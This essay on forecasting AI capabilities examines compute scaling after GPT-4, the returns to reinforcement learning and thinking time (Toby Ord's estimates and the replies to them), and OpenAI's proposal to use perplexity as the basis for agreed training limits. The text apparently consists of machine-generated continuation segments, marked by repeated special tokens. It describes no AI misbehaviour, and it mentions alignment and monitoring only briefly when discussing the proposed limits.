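The three curves are nearly the same from 20% to 50%. More than half of the difference between Davidson's gap and the bell curve's comes from the last tenth of tasks, where progress is fastest under his assumptions and slowest under the bell curve. Davidson's fast finish seems more plausible if the hardest tasks mostly need the same general ability as slightly easier ones, and a slow finish seems more plausible if they are unusual tasks that need their own data, equipment or long training.

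We can't determine the width of the gap from GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, because both forecasting models place them before the curve starts to rise. On the middle estimates, GPT-4's effective compute was at most about 8 × 10²⁶ 2020-FLOP, more than 3 orders of magnitude below the point where Davidson's best-guess curve begins. On that curve, none of the three GPT models could readily perform any of the tasks.

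## Whether models after GPT-4 gained as much per unit of compute

Counting further jumps only works if the next order of magnitude (OOM) of compute adds about as much ability as the earlier ones did. The models after GPT-4 gained more per FLOP of training than GPT-4 had gained over GPT-3, but mostly because developers had begun to use compute in new ways. It is therefore unclear whether the rate measured from GPT-2 to GPT-4 still applies.

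### Training compute since GPT-4

Up to GPT-4, each whole-number version of GPT used roughly a hundred times more training compute than the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Outside estimates put GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, at about ten times GPT-4's compute, or 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about half of a hundredfold increase on a logarithmic scale. Some estimates are two or three times higher.

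GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That would make it the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor. If GPT-4.5 took ten times as much compute as GPT-4, GPT-5 was less than 1 OOM above GPT-4. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. The largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, but they often did not produce the best models.

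The general trend gives only a rough idea of the training compute of GPT-6, GPT-6.2, Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and Gemini 4. If compute grew fivefold a year from GPT-3, the largest run of 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 2.4 orders of magnitude more than GPT-4. The best models of 2025 used far less than that trend predicts, so those of 2026 may too. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Anthropic charged about five times as much for Claude Mythos Preview as for its previous best model, which suggests a larger network, though prices also depend on demand.

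Spending is easier to track than the size of individual training runs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's was growing threefold. But the money also pays for experiments and for serving customers, so we can't infer the size of any one training run from it. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are therefore better test cases than their successors.

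### What GPT-4.5 gained from more pretraining

GPT-4.5 was the nearest thing to a repeat of the earlier jumps, since OpenAI made it mainly by pretraining a larger model. Measuring its gain requires a scale that covers models from different years. Epoch AI built one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, by combining many benchmarks with item response theory, a method that designers of school and aptitude tests use. It models a score as

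$$\text{score of model } m \text{ on test } b = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, the method can place old and new models on one scale even if no single test suits them all. It also makes equal steps on the scale a matter of convention, as log-odds did for MMLU.

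Anthropic has its own version with hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published scores on this version alongside pretraining loss. The table's figures come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
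|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. If GPT-4o took about as much compute as GPT-4, which fits how little OpenAI's pretraining loss changed in those years, then using 10 times as much pretraining compute added about 10 points.

That is close to the earlier rate of about 12 points per OOM of physical compute. Epoch AI's public index has recently risen by 16.6 points a year. Epoch AI found that this growth sped up by 90% in April 2024, so the earlier pace was roughly 9 points a year, while the largest training runs were growing by 0.7 OOMs a year. The comparison mixes two versions of the index, and the compute figure for GPT-4.5 could be wrong by a factor of three. Still, the comparison gives little support to the common view that pretraining stopped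 working with GPT-4.5.

GPT-4.5 disappointed people because cheaper alternatives worked better. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI's o3 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher. At 10 points per OOM, OpenAI would have needed 2.2 OOMs of extra pretraining for that gain. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. The 10-point gain from 3.5 to 3.7 matched GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4o.

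### What GPT-5 gained by other means

Epoch AI used METR's time horizons to compare the generations because newer models score too close to the maximum on MMLU and HumanEval. GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's.

| | Growth in time horizon | Doublings | Physical compute, OOMs | Doublings per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
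| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 36-fold | 5.2 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 25-fold | 4.6 | under 1 | over 4.6 |

In raw FLOP, the return on training compute rose with each generation. Epoch AI used METR's first estimate for GPT-4. METR has since published lower estimates, which would move some of the gain from the second row to the third. Someone extrapolating from GPT-4's rate would have expected fewer than three doublings from GPT-5's extra compute.

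Gains per year also increased. METR originally found that time horizons grew about 3.3-fold a year, and on more recent models the figure is about tenfold, according to *METR Time Horizons*. But Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because developers haven't aimed much of their recent training at working under such limits.

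### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

In the newer kind of reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions or programming tasks. Training then makes the reasoning in its successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way learn to write out long chains of thought, try several approaches and correct their mistakes before answering. They are called "reasoning models", and OpenAI introduced its first, o1, in September 2024.

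Before then, developers typically spent about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let them match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute, though the saving varies by benchmark. In its example, a developer who had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result with $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training.

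Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time to give GPT-4.5 the same post-training. Reinforcement learning on a larger model needs more experiments, each of which costs more, and more problems that people must first collect or design. Competitors were ahead in programming, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI therefore scaled up post-training on a smaller model. GPT-5's final training run was cheaper than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI's total spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

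FLOP spent on reinforcement learning are training FLOP and could be added to the total, but they had a very different effect from FLOP spent on pretraining. Pretraining GPT-4o with 1% more compute would have changed almost nothing, but a similar fraction spent on reinforcement learning produced a new kind of model. It is also unclear whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote practice problems for it.

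Thinking time fits the scale even less well, because a user can change it after training. The same model can therefore appear at different heights on a graph of ability against training compute. In OpenAI's charts for o1, using a hundred times as much compute per question raised the model's score on the AIME, a competition for strong US high school students, from about 20% to 80%.

### Ord's estimate of what reinforcement learning costs

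In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares the slopes of the same charts to argue that most of this progress won't last. A hundredfold increase in run-time compute took o1 from 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute took it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning alone would take a 10,000-fold increase, or four OOMs instead of two. OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits this, with four OOMs of reinforcement learning raising the score from about 26% to 88%.

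Ord then converts these figures into GPT jumps. Earlier studies had estimated that a model needs about 1,000 times (3 OOMs) more run-time compute to match the benefit of 100 times more training compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many OOMs as run-time compute, so one jump takes 6 OOMs more reinforcement learning compute, or a millionfold increase. Ord calls this an educated guess.

Despite such poor returns, scaling reinforcement learning could still be worthwhile at first, because it adds little to total compute while its share is small. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a model's pretraining compute, multiplying it by ten raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Ord estimated in November 2025 that developers had already increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while no more than doubling the cost of training. By Ord's rule, this increase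 was equivalent to about one GPT jump, which agrees reasonably well with the 25-fold gain in time horizon from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Scaling up reinforcement learning adds little to total training compute only while it uses much less compute than pre-training. xAI seems to have reached the point where the two are equal with Grok 4 in July 2025. From that point, ten times more reinforcement learning requires 5.5 times more total compute, and each further tenfold increase requires almost ten times more. Another millionfold increase would require replacing each chip in xAI's data centre with five new data centres and using five years of the world's electricity.

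Developers can still let models think longer, but this raises the cost of each use. Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.6 with 3.7, a reasoning model probably derived from it. Most of the improvement came from chains of thought about 30 times as long, and a smaller part came from better reasoning at the same length. By Ord's conversion rate, 30 times as much thinking is worth 1 OOM of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning methods save the same amount of pretraining compute in total, so perhaps much of the saving just moves cost from the developer's training budget to the customer's bill.

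### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer output useful, but doubts the figure of 10,000 because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the original charts and the slopes come from only a few points. A better algorithm can also change the slope. In one academic comparison, Scaled RL improved more than twice as fast per OOM as GRPO, a common alternative, though the comparison used far less compute than OpenAI did. If developers have doubled the slope since o3, each jump takes half as many OOMs, and Ord's figure of a million falls to a thousand.

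Kaplan's figures provide another check on Ord's rule, which implies that an OOM of reinforcement learning is worth a third of an OOM of pretraining. Ord estimates that o3 used about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1, and o3 scored 6.5 points higher on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 gained 10 points from an OOM of pretraining. These gains suggest that an OOM of reinforcement learning was worth about 0.65 OOMs of pretraining, roughly twice what Ord's rule implies. A GPT jump would then take about 3 OOMs of reinforcement learning. This estimate relies on a single pair of reasoning models, o1 and o3, which may have differed in other ways.

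In 2025, Epoch AI had been more optimistic still, writing that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. The estimates for a gain the size of one GPT generation therefore vary enormously:

| How the developer adds compute | Increase for one GPT jump |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, as from GPT-2 to GPT-4 | about 100-fold |
| Thinking time | about 1,000-fold |
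| Reinforcement learning, by Ord's rule | about 1,000,000-fold |
| Reinforcement learning, from o1 and o3 on Anthropic's index | about 1,000-fold |
| Reinforcement learning, by Epoch AI's 2025 comparison | 100-fold or less |

Epoch AI also replied to Ord's worry about running costs, arguing that the cost of a given level of performance falls quickly once a model has reached it. In April 2025, OpenAI's small model o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score, at around a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimated that costs generally fall by a factor of five to ten each year, but cautioned that small models trained to imitate larger ones may do better on benchmarks than on real work. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference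 scaling* also disputes that rising running costs explain the recent gains.

If costs keep falling by a factor of five to ten each year, it will take about three to four years for a gain that at first needs 1,000 times more thinking to cost no more than the old performance did.

This complicates Davidson's gap, because AI can readily perform a task only if using it is profitable. Suppose the first model able to do some task costs $50,000 to use, and a person charges $2,000. If the price falls tenfold a year, AI can readily perform the task two years later at $500, even if nobody has trained a larger model. Part of the fall comes from cheaper chips, which don't count as effective training compute, so the share of tasks AI can readily perform would rise without an increase in that compute.

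### Text prediction as a yardstick

If training compute no longer tracks ability, perhaps a direct measure of what pretraining achieves would do better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a huge amount of data. The proposal was to compare models by perplexity, which is the loss in another form:

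$$\ln(\text{perplexity}) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 2 means that the next token is, on average, as hard for the model to predict as a coin toss. If OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms, GPT-4o's 0.904 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.47 and GPT-4.5's 0.876 to 2.40.

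*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expected further transformative abilities to appear between about 0.68 and 0.70. The proposal was for developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to pass them until they could better understand and monitor their models.

OpenAI also released the perplexity of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own projects. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Pretraining then began to improve again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration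 in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), calling loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objected that loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, and so misses much of what makes models capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the clearest example, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 at roughly the same loss. Kaplan also objected that developers could change the measured loss by changing how they train or test, and that a limit on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

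The progress that loss misses can be partly measured in models whose weights anyone can download. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* fits the index scores of 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to their release date and their perplexity before post-training. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models were improving by 13.3 points a year, so about half the progress (52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%) didn't depend on better text prediction. Whether the same split holds for the leading closed models is unknown.

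Loss was again a poor guide to the capabilities of OpenAI's models in 2026, but this time it predicted too much improvement. GPT-4.5 gained 10 points as loss fell by 0.028. If that relation held, a fall of 0.156 a year would add about 56 points a year, over three times the recent trend. Public capability indices showed no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a note in which METR researchers hypothesized that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, which could explain the mismatch.

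The fall may have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research and spare compute at once. Ord suspects that the fall is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it has little test data. Either way, the numbers are a weak basis for estimating a new rate of return on pretraining.

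### Two readings of the record

On one reading, ability kept rising at the same rate per OOM of effective compute after GPT-4, but algorithms supplied more of the OOMs. The numbers fit this reading well. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the time horizon doubled 5.2 times over about 3.4 OOMs of effective compute, or 1.5 times per OOM. For GPT-5, if physical compute added 0.5 to 1 OOM, the standard threefold annual gain in pretraining added 1.1 over two and a half years, and reasoning methods added the 1 OOM that Epoch AI estimates, the total is 2.6 to 3.1 OOMs. The time horizon doubled 4.6 times from GPT-4 to GPT-5, or 1.5 to 1.8 times per OOM, which is as good as before or slightly better.

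This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because any technique that raises scores adds effective compute by definition. Algorithms seem to have contributed less when measured in other ways. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains amount to less than a doubling of efficiency each year.

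The other reading is that the rate from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was specific to pretraining, and that developers have since been getting the early gains of a different method, which take little compute. The timing of the speed-ups supports this. A 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that each company sped up once, with OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubling in pace in 2024 and Anthropic's doing so only in late 2025. The blogger suggests that both were adopting reinforcement learning on a large scale, at different times. If so, the faster pace reflects the adoption of one technique, and neither rate need apply to whatever developers scale next.

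Both readings fit the record up to GPT-5, but they lead to very different forecasts. If algorithmic efficiency keeps improving as fast as it did from 2023 to 2025, another gain as large as GPT-4's takes only about 1 OOM more physical training compute. If developers have exhausted the reinforcement learning gains that took little compute and must scale it further at Ord's rate, the same gain takes 6 OOMs. A return to scaling pretraining, which OpenAI seems to have begun in 2026, would bring the requirement back to about 2 OOMs.
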